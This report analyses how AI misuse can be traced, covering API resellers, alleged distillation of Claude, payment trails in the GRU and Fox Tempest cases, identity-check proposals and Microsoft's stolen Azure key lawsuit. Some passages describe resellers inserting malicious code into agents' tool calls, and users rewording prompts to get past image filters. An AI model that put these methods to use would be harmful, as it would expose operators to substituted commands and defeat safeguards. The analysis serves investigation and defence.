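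*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, ten of which charged less than the official price. The researchers compared the resellers' answers to factual questions with those from the official services, and found differences at seven of the ten cheaper resellers and two of the ten others. With so few services, the gap between the groups could be chance (p = 0.07). When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of reseller and model, seven had switched between passing and failing. A later test is therefore only a rough guide to which model a reseller was using on the day of an incident.

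The researchers found that five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. At the six services where they could check account balances, the charges matched the reported usage to the cent, even at one of the resellers that had reported extra tokens. A bill can therefore match the reported usage exactly and still show a token count that does not appear in the provider's log. The extra tokens might be hidden instructions that the reseller added, or they might not exist at all, and the customer cannot tell which.

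The sample probably makes the market look better than it is, because Wu and colleagues only included services with an English interface that accepted a credit card or PayPal. They found no malicious additions in the 3,332 answers they screened. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports some in a larger and rougher sample of 428 services. One of 28 paid services and eight of 400 free ones inserted malicious code into tool calls, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that a further 18 services misused credentials that passed through them.

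About 2% of the services altered commands, which weakens provider logs as otherwise good evidence. Even if a provider's log shows that the model returned a harmless command, the operator's machine may have run a harmful one substituted by the reseller. The operator then looks responsible for an action that neither the operator nor the model chose. Comparing the provider's log with the transcript on the operator's machine would reveal the change, if both survive.

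Resellers' own logs can't settle such a dispute, because the reseller controls them. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) points out that a dishonest service could hide which model it used or invent usage while returning a normal-looking answer. The paper proposes a service that produces verifiable records of its routing and charges, but resellers who rely on fraudulent accounts are unlikely to adopt it.

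### The accusations and the replies

Babu reported in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that the three companies accused in February did not immediately respond to requests for comment. OpenAI had made similar accusations against Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Readers have reason to want the underlying evidence because Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accused, and Anthropic also used its February post to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

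In July 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Outside researchers objected that nobody had published evidence for the claim, and some credited Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, to the company's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

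On 8 September, the US government published a fuller accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). In it, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had copied American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They said the companies used resellers, known as "transfer stations", that "undermine traceability", and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. A shared subscription, like a shared API key, may identify only the employer, not the developer who used it.

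For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the models copied and the skills extracted, but no accounts, payments or network addresses. Some of the dates cannot be right. The agencies say DeepSeek copied models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 the following month. The agencies also date R1 to early 2025, before either model was released. This may be careless editing, perhaps a list of models from a longer period placed under the wrong heading, but readers who cannot see the evidence can judge the claim only by the list.

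Anthropic's own account also doesn't support the agencies' claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's report, published the same month, does not mention Fable in its description of Moonshot's campaign, in which the vast majority of forwarded requests went to Opus models. Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and it describes attempts by Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, to use Fable. Anthropic selected the cases it published, so it may have left out other evidence against Moonshot.

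Five companies appear in both the agencies' list and Anthropic's. The overlap may not be independent confirmation, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities and the agencies may have relied on them. StepFun appears only in the agencies' list, and Xiaomi and SenseTime only in Anthropic's.

Chinese officials rejected the accusations without addressing particular accounts. In July, China's commerce ministry replied to the Moonshot claim in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the statement, observed that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. After the September advisory, a foreign ministry spokesperson urged the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears",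 according to Chan's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

Much of that reply concerns whether distillation is wrong. It does not explain why requests from thousands of accounts with false details would contain metadata matching Moonshot's senior staff. But nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the match. Anthropic wrote in February that it was publishing to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", yet it released no metadata, addresses or payment details. Its September report lists domains and a network address for the dating-app operation, but nothing comparable for the distillation campaigns. Anthropic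 may have withheld this evidence to protect its detection methods, or the customers whose conversations the companies forwarded.

Outsiders could test the forwarding claim without Anthropic's help. If Moonshot answered some Kimi customers with Claude, those customers may have saved the answers, and researchers could compare them with output from both models, much as Zhang and colleagues did with resellers. A clear match to Claude would support the claim, but it would not show which accounts Moonshot used or who paid for them.

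## Payment trails and identity checks when computing power is bought

An operator usually has to buy more than model access. An agent needs a machine to run on, and the operator may also rent a proxy or register a domain name for a website. Each seller keeps its own billing record. An operator who hosts the model on rented hardware leaves no log with a model provider, but still has to pay for the hardware. Investigators can search these records for the payer's name and check whether purchases under different names came from the same buyer.

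### Who holds the payer's name

| Payment | What the seller sees | Who may know the payer's name | How firmly anyone checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank card | Card number, and the name and address the buyer typed | The bank that issued the card | Firmly, since banks must identify their customers |
| Prepaid card | Much the same | The card's issuer, if the buyer had to register | Anything from a bank's check to none |
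| Cloud credits | A balance on the account | The cloud company, or whoever gave out the credits | No better than the check at sign-up |
| Invoice to a company | Company name, contact person, bank account that paid | The seller, the company and its bank | Firmly for the company, less so for whoever controls it |
| Cryptocurrency | A wallet address | An exchange, if the payer bought the coins there | A bank-style check at a regulated exchange, otherwise none |

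A bank knows who its cardholder is, but not whether the cardholder made a particular purchase. Theft victims usually dispute charges they don't recognise, so six months of undisputed payments to a model provider are fair evidence that the cardholder knew about them. The evidence is weaker for a company card with hundreds of charges a month, because the company may not notice an extra one.

American issuers generally have to identify the holder of a reloadable prepaid card, but shops sell gift cards to anyone. A company selling computing power can usually tell from the leading digits of a card number that the card is prepaid, and can refuse it if it wants better records. If the company accepts an unregistered card, an investigator may learn only where and when somebody bought the card.

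Cloud companies give credits to new customers, start-ups and researchers. Spending these credits creates a usage record but no payment, so there is no bank record of it to identify the customer. The application for the credits may be the best evidence of who the customer is. A start-up programme may have required the founders' names and a company website, while a free trial may have required little more than an email address.

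A customer who is invoiced pays after using the service, so the seller has its own reason to find out who the customer is. The seller will often have a contract, a named contact and a record of a transfer from the company's bank account. These identify the company well, but not the employee who ran the agent. They are also weaker evidence of who is responsible if the customer is a shell company whose director only lends a name.

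Bitcoin's public ledger records every transfer between addresses, but not the names of the people who control them. Spending from an address requires its private key, so a payment proves that the payer had that key, just as an API request proves that the sender had an API key. An exchange that sold the coins for ordinary money may have a copy of the buyer's passport, but an investigator first has to trace the coins back to that exchange.

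### Agents that pay from their own wallets

Some agents now hold cryptocurrency and spend it without anyone approving each payment. In August 2024 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, announced that one AI agent had used cryptocurrency to buy output from another agent's language model. He pointed out that agents cannot open bank accounts but can have crypto wallets. In 2025 Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol that lets a website set a price for a single request and lets software pay it without opening an account.

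If a provider sold model access this way, its log could contain a wallet address instead of an account, and the investigator would have to find out who funded the wallet. A company that hosts wallets may have a verified name for the customer. If the agent earned the money by selling something, the payments would trace back to the agent's buyers, who may never have heard of the operator.

The time of a payment is also less informative when an agent pays. A person paying by card is probably at a computer, but an agent can renew its own server while its operator is asleep, or months after the operator has lost interest.

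### The money behind DCLeaks and Guccifer 2.0

In July 2018 a US grand jury charged twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over the hacking and leaking of Democratic Party documents during the 2016 election. The indictment, *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (2018), predates AI agents capable of such work by years, but it is relevant because payments connected operations that were supposed to look separate, even though the buyers used false names.

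The officers allegedly published documents through two invented personas. DCLeaks claimed to be a group of American activists, and Guccifer 2.0 claimed to be a lone Romanian hacker. According to the indictment, the same funds paid for both personas and the hacking.

| Shared source of money | What it paid for | What the purchases connected |
|---|---|---|
| One bitcoin address | A VPN account and a server in Malaysia | Guccifer 2.0's Twitter account and the DCLeaks website |
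| An account at a cryptocurrency service | The DCLeaks domain and a rented server | DCLeaks and, through the email address on the server lease, the phishing of Clinton's campaign chairman |
| A bitcoin mining operation | The DCLeaks domain, a domain written into malware, and lookalike Google domains | DCLeaks, the malware on the Democratic National Committee's network, and the phishing |

The officers bought the VPN account on about 14 March 2016 with funds from one bitcoin address. On about 28 April they spent the remaining funds on the Malaysian server, which later hosted DCLeaks. In July they used the VPN to log in to Guccifer 2.0's Twitter account. The bitcoin ledger alone would have shown only two payments from one address. To link DCLeaks to Guccifer 2.0, an investigator would also need to know what each payment bought and which network address was used to log in to the Twitter account.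 Different companies held those records.

The group's bookkeeping provided another link. The officers used hundreds of email accounts for their purchases, sometimes a new one for each purchase, but sent many of the payment requests to a few dedicated accounts. One of these received hundreds of requests from about 100 email accounts. On 1 February 2016 it received an instruction to send exactly 0.026043 bitcoin to a particular address. A matching transaction soon appeared on the ledger, and a match on both the address and such a precise amount is unlikely to be a coincidence.

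The sellers' customer files were much less useful by comparison. The buyer of the DCLeaks domain gave the name of a fictitious New Yorker, "Carrie Feehan", and some sellers accepted addresses such as "usa Denver AZ". Newly mined coins also have no previous owner, so no exchange had identified a customer at the start of the trail. But the officers spent coins from the same mining operation on several parts of the campaign, which let investigators group the purchases.

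A shared wallet doesn't prove that the same people ran the operations it funded, because a supplier who rents servers for several criminals could pay for unrelated operations from one wallet. Prosecutors also say that outside exchangers helped the officers move funds. But a common supplier is less plausible in this case because the officers sometimes made payments from the same computers they used to create and test phishing emails.

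The indictment doesn't explain how investigators got from "Carrie Feehan" to twelve named officers with ranks and units. It does describe searches made on a Moscow server a few hours before Guccifer 2.0's first post, for phrases that then appeared in the post. Billing records would not contain those searches. The names probably came from intelligence or seized data, with the payments showing that the operations were connected. An indictment is also only an accusation, which prosecutors would still have to prove at trial.

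In a case involving an agent, an investigator could look for the same overlap by comparing the card or wallet that paid for model access with the one that paid for the server. The model provider would have one payment record and the cloud host would have the other.

### Fox Tempest and the checks it passed

Many of the sellers in 2016 seem to have checked almost nothing. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a criminal group, which Microsoft calls Fox Tempest, that had helped other criminals disguise malware as legitimate software since at least May 2025. The group used Artifact Signing, a Microsoft cloud service that issues 72-hour certificates vouching for a program's source. This service did require customers to prove their identity to get a certificate, and Fox Tempest allegedly passed the check hundreds of times.

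Microsoft sued four unnamed defendants in New York in May 2026. According to Internet Cases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation* (2026), the complaint alleges that two of them created more than 580 fraudulent tenants (customer organisations' separate areas of Microsoft's cloud) and sold the resulting certificates to the other two and to other criminals. On 22 May the court granted a preliminary injunction, finding that Microsoft was likely to win, though that is not a final judgment.

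Descriptions of the identities differ. Microsoft thinks the group "very likely" used stolen identities from the United States and Canada. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026), published the same day, describes fabricated identities and the impersonation of real organisations, and the court's opinion mentions shell companies and forged government IDs. The group may well have used all of these, but they aren't equally useful to an investigator. Tracing a stolen identity leads to a real person who wasn't involved, and there is nobody to find behind an invented one. A shell company gives an investigator more to trace, because somebody filed its registration and probably paid for it.

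How much a passed check proves depends on who is applying. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 1,000 applicants uses a false identity, and that the check approves 99% of honest applicants and 10% of false ones. Only about 1 in 10,000 approved accounts then has a false name. An investigator, however, is interested in accounts that did harm, and people who plan harm have more reason to lie. If 60% of them apply under a false identity, about 13% of their approved accounts have a false name. If they get their identities from a specialist whose applications succeed 90% of the time, the share is

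$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.99} \approx 0.58$$

So the same check can be very reliable for customers in general but wrong for most of the accounts that investigators care about.

Microsoft has described a group based in Vietnam, Storm-1152, that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale and also sold tools for getting past identity checks. When an account has been bought, the person on the ID, the person who passed the check and the person who uses the account can be three different people.

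Most of the evidence connecting Fox Tempest's tenants came from outside identity checks. Microsoft found that all the signing activity used an email address associated with a very small number of network addresses. A public code repository contained configuration files that matched the group's website. Cryptocurrency analysis linked the group to affiliates of several ransomware gangs, with proceeds in the millions. Investigators also posed as customers and dealt with a seller called SamCodeSign, who charged between $5,000 and $9,500, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Takes Down Fox Tempest for Providing Ransomware-Enabling Signing Tool* (2026) reports.

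This was enough to shut down much of the service but not to name anyone. When Microsoft announced the case on 19 May, it was still working with the FBI and Europol to find out who ran the group. Microsoft had revoked more than 200 certificates the previous October without stopping the service. It eventually removed over 1,000 accounts and subscriptions, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft disrupts cybercrime service that abused software verification systems en masse*.

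Fox Tempest's customers were a step further from Microsoft's records, much like the customers of a reseller of model access. A ransomware gang uploaded its file to Fox Tempest, which signed it under its own account, so Microsoft's register of tenants had no entry for the gang. Fox Tempest's own records might list the gang. Its Google Forms order form asked buyers for a link to their forum account, so investigators who obtained the answers could have a partial customer list, though only of pseudonyms.

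### Customer identification by sellers of computing power

Banks must identify their customers, and several proposals would extend that duty to companies that sell computing power. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require these companies to identify customers who buy more than a threshold amount of computing power. The threshold would be high enough to cover the developers of the most advanced models and exempt most other customers. Sellers would keep records on the customers above it and report high-risk ones to the government.

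A high threshold limits the burden on privacy and access, because ordinary customers never reach it. For the same reason, the scheme would not have affected either case. The GRU officers allegedly laundered a little over $95,000 to pay for domains and modest servers, and Fox Tempest needed certificates more than processing power. An agent that calls a hosted model also needs very little computing power of its own. Egan and Heim designed the scheme to track who trains powerful models, and they acknowledge that it would not address every risk from AI.

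The Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a much broader rule that would require US companies renting out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of foreign customers who open or maintain accounts of any size. According to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer?* (2024), the companies would also have to keep track of all their customers' identities, make sure that foreign resellers run their own identification programmes, and report certain transactions involving large AI models.

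In *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*, Wilson Sonsini expected foreign customers to face more questions about who owns them and how they use the service. The checks would also burden small hosts, since a company with a few thousand customers has fewer staff to examine passports than Amazon does. The proposal allowed sellers to tailor their programmes to their size, but i2Coalition, a hosting industry group, pointed out in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that most of its members are small or medium-sized businesses.

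The proposal has a more basic problem in catching impostors because the duty to verify applies to foreigners. The GRU's buyers gave American names and addresses, and Fox Tempest probably used American and Canadian identities. A seller would first have to notice that a supposed New Yorker was foreign. The rule might still have forced the GRU officers to find better documents or foreign hosts, since they leased servers in Arizona and Illinois and even a light check would have exposed the address "usa Denver AZ". But they already had a server in Malaysia, and a state intelligence service can issue genuine passports in invented names, which inspecting the document would not reveal.

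In the Fox Tempest case, the group passed Microsoft's identity checks, so a legal duty to run such checks would probably have changed little at sign-up. A duty to keep the evidence might have helped more. If a seller stores the documents from 580 applications, investigators can look for a photograph, template or phone number that appears in several of them. A match could connect the accounts even if every name is false.

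Commerce does not appear to have finalized the rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, one of the two orders behind the rule, but not the older one, which called for identity checks.

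The department's latest rule on rented computing power, which took effect on 19 November 2026, instead covers exports of advanced chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to supply "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). From 2009 until the rule took effect, the department had held that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power over the internet, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

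"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (a measure of chip speed), which is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The licence requirement doesn't apply below that threshold. Above it, a data centre has good reason to find out who ultimately owns its customer, but it can do that without learning which employee runs an agent. Neither the GRU officers nor Fox Tempest would have come close to the threshold.

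### Identity checks by model providers

These rules apply to sellers of computing infrastructure. They may not cover a provider that sells only its model's output, so such providers in the United States have largely decided for themselves which customers to check.

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced identity verification for organisations that want to use some of its most advanced models through the API. Verification requires a government ID, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. If Microsoft had applied the same limit, Fox Tempest could have used each identity about four times a year and would have needed about 145 identities to open 580 tenants in a year. Microsoft doesn't say how many identities the group had. A group that can forge documents might manage 145, but each additional forgery would give the seller another chance to detect the fraud.

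These checks had serious gaps in 2026. Whatever verification Anthropic applied did not stop somebody from opening nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in Alibaba's pool. Verifying a reseller's owner also leaves the reseller's customers unverified.

If the GRU officers had used a hosted model that checked identity, they would have had to show an ID. They could have shown a false one or used someone else's account. Either way, the provider would have had a document or an account to compare with other evidence, which is more than the name "Carrie Feehan" provided.

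Identity checks also create problems for legitimate customers. Some people have no document that the provider accepts, or live in a country that it doesn't support. A dissident may reasonably not want a provider to keep their passport alongside a record of their questions about the government. The files can also leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' government IDs through an outside customer-service company. Stolen ID images can help impostors pass identity checks, so a provider that collects them carelessly can make everyone's checks less reliable.

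### Identifiers that bind an agent to a person

Another approach is to identify the agent wherever it acts, so that a victim doesn't have to start from a provider's or host's customer records. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, use "thin" identification to mean tying each AI action to a human, and compare it with the identity rules for banks. "Thick" identification means telling one AI agent from another, so that the law can penalise the right one. If an operator runs seventeen copies of an agent that hand work to each other and to other companies' models, it is not obvious how many agents there are.

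One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company run by AI agents and owned by identifiable humans. It could hold money, sign contracts and be a defendant in court. The law would recognise its actions only if they included a digital certificate unique to the company. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. An agent that pays from its own wallet would then be spending the company's money, and an investigator could trace the certificate to the owner.

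Like an API key, a certificate lets whoever can use it act in the company's name. Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to guard their certificates, because a careless manager could lose the company's assets. That risk gives a legitimate business a good reason to be careful, but it has less effect on someone who sets up an A-corp to rent out its certificate, keeps no assets in the company, and abandons it after a complaint.

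Fox Tempest allegedly ran much the same business with software, selling signatures under other people's names. The signatures relied on Microsoft certificates that were supposed to connect each program to a verified publisher. These certificates expired after three days, but the group obtained more. If websites began to refuse agents without certificates, demand for rented certificates would grow. A registry of A-corps would need better identity checks than Microsoft had, or at least a quick way to cancel certificates.

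The GRU officers would not have registered an A-corp in their own names. Requiring certificates could have made a difference only if hosts and websites had refused to deal with anyone without a certificate. The officers were also doing the work by hand in 2016. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption will not be enough and want the law to require A-corps.

Some proposals would identify an agent's developer rather than its operator. In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan argues that regulators should require a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another, recording the instructions, the output and the agent's developer. If agents from three companies were involved in a loss, this would help a court decide which one caused it. But the developer is often not the operator. If a criminal misuses a popular open-source agent, this identifier leads to the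 programmers who wrote it.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes decentralised identifiers, a technical standard that lets an agent prove cryptographically that it is the same agent as before, without a central registry. An agent can have such an identifier without anyone knowing who operates it, so somebody would still have to check the operator's identity and record which agents they operate. There could be many such records to keep up to date, since the paper reports that machine identities, including API keys and agents' accounts, already outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1. The US standards agency NIST began a project on agent identity in 2026.

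How much privacy an agent's owner loses depends on who can look them up. If an agent shows the same identifier everywhere, a pharmacy, a newspaper and a political party could compare their records and work out that one person's agent had visited all three, even if none of them knew the person's name. Using a different identifier for each website would prevent this if only the registry could link the identifiers. Someone harmed by the agent would then have to ask the registry for the owner's name.

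## Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen Azure OpenAI keys

An identity check at sign-up shows who opened an account, but someone who copies the account's API key can use the account without being checked. In late July 2024, Microsoft found that its customers' keys were being used to generate prohibited images on the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. It concluded that thieves had taken the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), dated 27 February and addressed to a federal court in Virginia, names four people as defendants.

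The requests came from people making pictures, but an agent using a stolen key would leave the same kind of entry in the provider's log. The billing records may well have been accurate, since Azure requires customers to give their real name, location and contact details, and an ordinary company has little reason to lie. An investigator could therefore have correctly traced a request from key to account to payer and still have identified the victim of a theft.

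### How the keys got out

Microsoft says its AI incident team first revoked a single stolen key, then saw more customers' keys appear on an anonymous message board and escalated the matter to a company-wide investigation.

An Azure key is a string of 52 random letters and digits. Even if upper and lower case count as the same letter, there are more than 10^80 possible keys, so nobody could have guessed one. A matching key still doesn't show how many people had a copy of it.

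Microsoft has described the theft in different ways. In the complaint, it alleged a pattern of systematic theft but said it didn't know exactly how the defendants got all the keys. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, which announced the amended complaint, it attributed the access to credentials "scraped from public sources". In May 2025, it said customers had left the credentials exposed on a public platform. These statements are compatible if Microsoft knew where some of the keys came from but not others.

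How someone got a key affects what investigators can learn from it. A thief who broke into a company's systems to get a key may have left traces there. If the company published the key by accident, anyone could have copied it, and several strangers could have used it in the same week. Posting a stolen key on a message board has the same effect. Even if Microsoft could prove that the account holder didn't send a request, it would still have to work out which person with a copy of the key sent it.

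Microsoft also mentions in its complaint that at least one defendant had been active on a website where people trade breached data. This suggests a possible source of keys but doesn't connect that defendant to any particular key.

### The account holder as victim

The stolen keys drew on Microsoft customers' balances. Microsoft alleges that the defendants knew this and intended it, partly to avoid paying for the service themselves. The company doesn't state how many keys the defendants took, how many customers lost money, how much they lost or whether it refunded them.

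Under the Microsoft Customer Agreement, a customer is responsible for "any use" of the products that breaks the agreement. Read literally, this could make a company responsible for images that a thief generated with its key. Microsoft instead treated the companies whose keys were stolen as victims and helped them improve their security. A customer might still be liable for carelessness with a key, but that would not mean the customer sent the requests.

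Microsoft's ordinary procedure for handling abuse also starts with the account holder. When reviewers confirm that an account has repeatedly produced prohibited content, Microsoft emails the customer and usually lets them explain before it suspends access. A company may first learn from this email that its key has leaked. It can then tell Microsoft facts that aren't in the log, such as that none of its products generate images.

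### Toolmakers, proxy operators and users

Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into people who made the tools, people who ran the proxies and people who generated the images. The people in each role left different evidence.

The toolmakers wrote de3u, a program for requesting images, and the proxy software that passed those requests to Azure. Someone who only writes software doesn't have to send requests to the model, so the provider's log may contain nothing about them. Evidence about them is more likely to be on the websites where programmers publish code. Two of the code repositories in the complaint were on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, so Microsoft may have had its own records of who registered the accounts behind them. Microsoft doesn't say whether it used those records.

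The proxy operators supplied the stolen keys and forwarded the requests, so Microsoft's log would contain a customer's key and resource number (an identifier for that customer's copy of the service) and an intermediary's network address. The resellers of Claude had to open their fraudulent accounts, which left sign-up details and payments to examine. Microsoft had no such details for the thieves because Storm-2139 used accounts that real companies had opened and paid for.

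The end users didn't need an account or a key. Microsoft received their prompts but not their network addresses. According to the complaint, the proxy logged the prompts and saved the images to an Amazon cloud computer in Virginia. The proxy's log may therefore have been the best record of who requested which image, and Amazon presumably had a customer file for whoever rented the computer. Microsoft doesn't say in the complaint whether it obtained either record.

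Some users also paid the proxy operators. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* describes a tip about a Discord server that allegedly offered Azure access for more than $100. Such a payment could help identify both the buyer and the seller, but it would not appear in Microsoft's billing records, and the complaint doesn't cite any particular payment as evidence against anyone.

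### What the complaint ties to each defendant

The original complaint listed ten defendants as "Does", the placeholder American courts use for people whose names a plaintiff doesn't know. The amended complaint names four people and describes the others by alias or location.

| Defendant | Apparent location | What Microsoft ties to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Arian Yadegarnia, "Fiz" | Iran | The de3u web page and code repository; stolen Azure keys |
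| Ricky Yuen, "cg-dot" | Hong Kong | A repository with a version of the proxy built for Google's cloud; what appear to be stolen Google keys |
| Alan Krysiak, "Drago" | United Kingdom | Proxy domains, stolen credentials, a version of the proxy for Azure and other services |
| Phát Phùng Tấn, "Asakuri" | Vietnam | Proxy domains, stolen credentials, a version of the proxy for Azure and other services |
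| Doe 2 | Illinois | A repository with the proxy software; Microsoft has dropped its claims for now |
| Doe 3, "Sekrit" | Austria | A website that formed part of the network |
| Does 4 to 7, four aliases | Not stated | Harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities |
| Does 8 to 10 | Argentina, Paraguay, Denmark | Use of the service, apparently without prohibited content |

Microsoft dropped its claims against Doe 2 to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, and can refile them. Its announcement mentions an unnamed person in Florida, but the complaint doesn't place that person there.

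These allegations vary in strength. A repository connects a person to software if Microsoft has correctly identified who controlled the repository's account. But programmers often copy and adapt public code, so having a version of the proxy doesn't show that someone ran it with stolen keys. To connect the four named people to stolen keys, Microsoft alleges that they possessed stolen credentials, or in Yuen's case what appear to be stolen ones. It doesn't identify the keys or explain where it found them.

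The case against Yuen is the least connected to Microsoft's own records. Microsoft accuses the other three named defendants, but not Yuen, of accessing Azure without authorisation. It accuses Yuen of supplying technology to get past its protections and taking part in the wider enterprise. If Google issued the apparently stolen keys, Google would have the log needed to check whether they worked and who owned them.

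The evidence against Doe 3 depends on a website, but the complaint spells its domain name two ways, one letter apart. The request for an order to secure the domain uses only one spelling. This looks like a typing error, and the complaint has others, including a signature page dated 2024. But a domain with one letter missing could belong to an unrelated person, so a reader should check the exhibits before relying on either spelling.

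Microsoft alleges that Does 8 to 10 knowingly used the service to get unauthorised access, but it gives no evidence of what they knew. Someone who bought cheap access from a Discord seller might not have realised that the seller was using stolen keys. Microsoft's count of users has also varied. The complaint lists seven, but Microsoft's May 2025 article says the complaint alleged that ten people used the tools.

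### How aliases became names

The complaint attributes the identifications to "investigation and discovery". Discovery lets parties to a lawsuit obtain evidence from each other and from outsiders, so the phrase could cover anything from searching public websites to obtaining a hosting company's payment records.

The order of events suggests that Microsoft needed more than its own logs to identify the defendants. It had known about the stolen keys since July 2024. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) dates the lawsuit to 19 December. Microsoft said then that it didn't know the defendants' names or where they lived, and CyberScoop reports that Microsoft could identify them only by their websites and tools. It named four of them ten weeks later.

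In between, the court issued a restraining order and a preliminary injunction that let Microsoft seize a website the group used. The court unsealed the case in mid-January, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025). Members of the group then began discussing the lawsuit on channels that Microsoft was watching. Microsoft said the disruption helped it investigate further, according to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI tools used in celebrity deepfake scheme*.

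In a post that Microsoft published as a screenshot, an anonymous user claimed that Fiz had leaked a first name, Arian, on two code-sharing services. The next post linked to a LinkedIn profile. If Fiz did leave the name in published code, that is decent evidence, because few people would put a stranger's name there by accident. The step from a first name to one particular profile is weaker. The profile in Microsoft's announcement had no posts and no followers, so little in it could confirm the match, and other programmers in Iran have the same first name. Microsoft may have had better evidence, but it didn't publish any.

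Other leads came by email. On 11 January 2025, somebody told one of Microsoft's lawyers that a person called Drago was using and selling Azure access, and that Drago's information was all public. The writer of another message told Microsoft that "the old guys you are trying to sue don't even sell anything" and accused people including Drago and Asakuri of running a proxy with more than 3,500 users.

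Microsoft suspected that some of these messages came from members of the group trying to shift the blame. Such members might know a lot about the operation, but they would also have a reason to accuse a rival. Two emails naming Drago could come from one person, or from two people who had read the same forum. Microsoft says the tips helped it name defendants, but it doesn't say which facts it confirmed by other means.

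The published evidence for the names consists of forum posts, tips and a social media profile, and none of it comes from an API key or a bill. Microsoft may have had some of the names in December and held them back, or a hosting company may have given it a subscriber's payment details during discovery, but nothing in the published case shows that either happened.

### What the key logs contributed

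Microsoft's logs still let the company see that someone was using customers' keys to generate prohibited images, decide which keys to cancel and work out which customers to warn. Microsoft says the defendants would have continued beyond September 2024 if it hadn't invalidated and replaced the stolen credentials.

Microsoft may also have been able to tell from the logs that the thefts were connected. A rogue employee could explain why one company's key was used to make celebrity images, but separate rogue employees are a poor explanation if the keys of several unrelated companies are used to send similar requests through the same proxy. The companies might share a software contractor, who would then be a suspect. Microsoft had the records to compare the accounts but doesn't say whether it did.

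Microsoft could also use the text of the requests. Its analysts found that users kept rewording prompts after the filters had blocked them, which a customer with a legitimate business would be unlikely to do thousands of times. The rewording is good evidence that the users knew the images were prohibited, but it doesn't reveal who they were.

Azure stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and stores none for customers whom Microsoft has allowed to turn off abuse monitoring. By the time Microsoft discovered the thefts in late July, the text of any request from May would normally have been deleted. The complaint describes fraudulent requests from 26 July onwards but dates the conspiracy to some time before July, so 26 July may reflect when Microsoft noticed the thefts more than when they began.

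The images also provided a link to Azure, because Microsoft attaches Content Credentials, a record of how an image was made, to those its service generates. The defendants' system could replace this record, but Microsoft says the credentials still helped it establish where many of the images came from. An investigator who finds such an image online can ask Microsoft to look for the request that produced it. That search would identify the key used and then the company it was stolen from.

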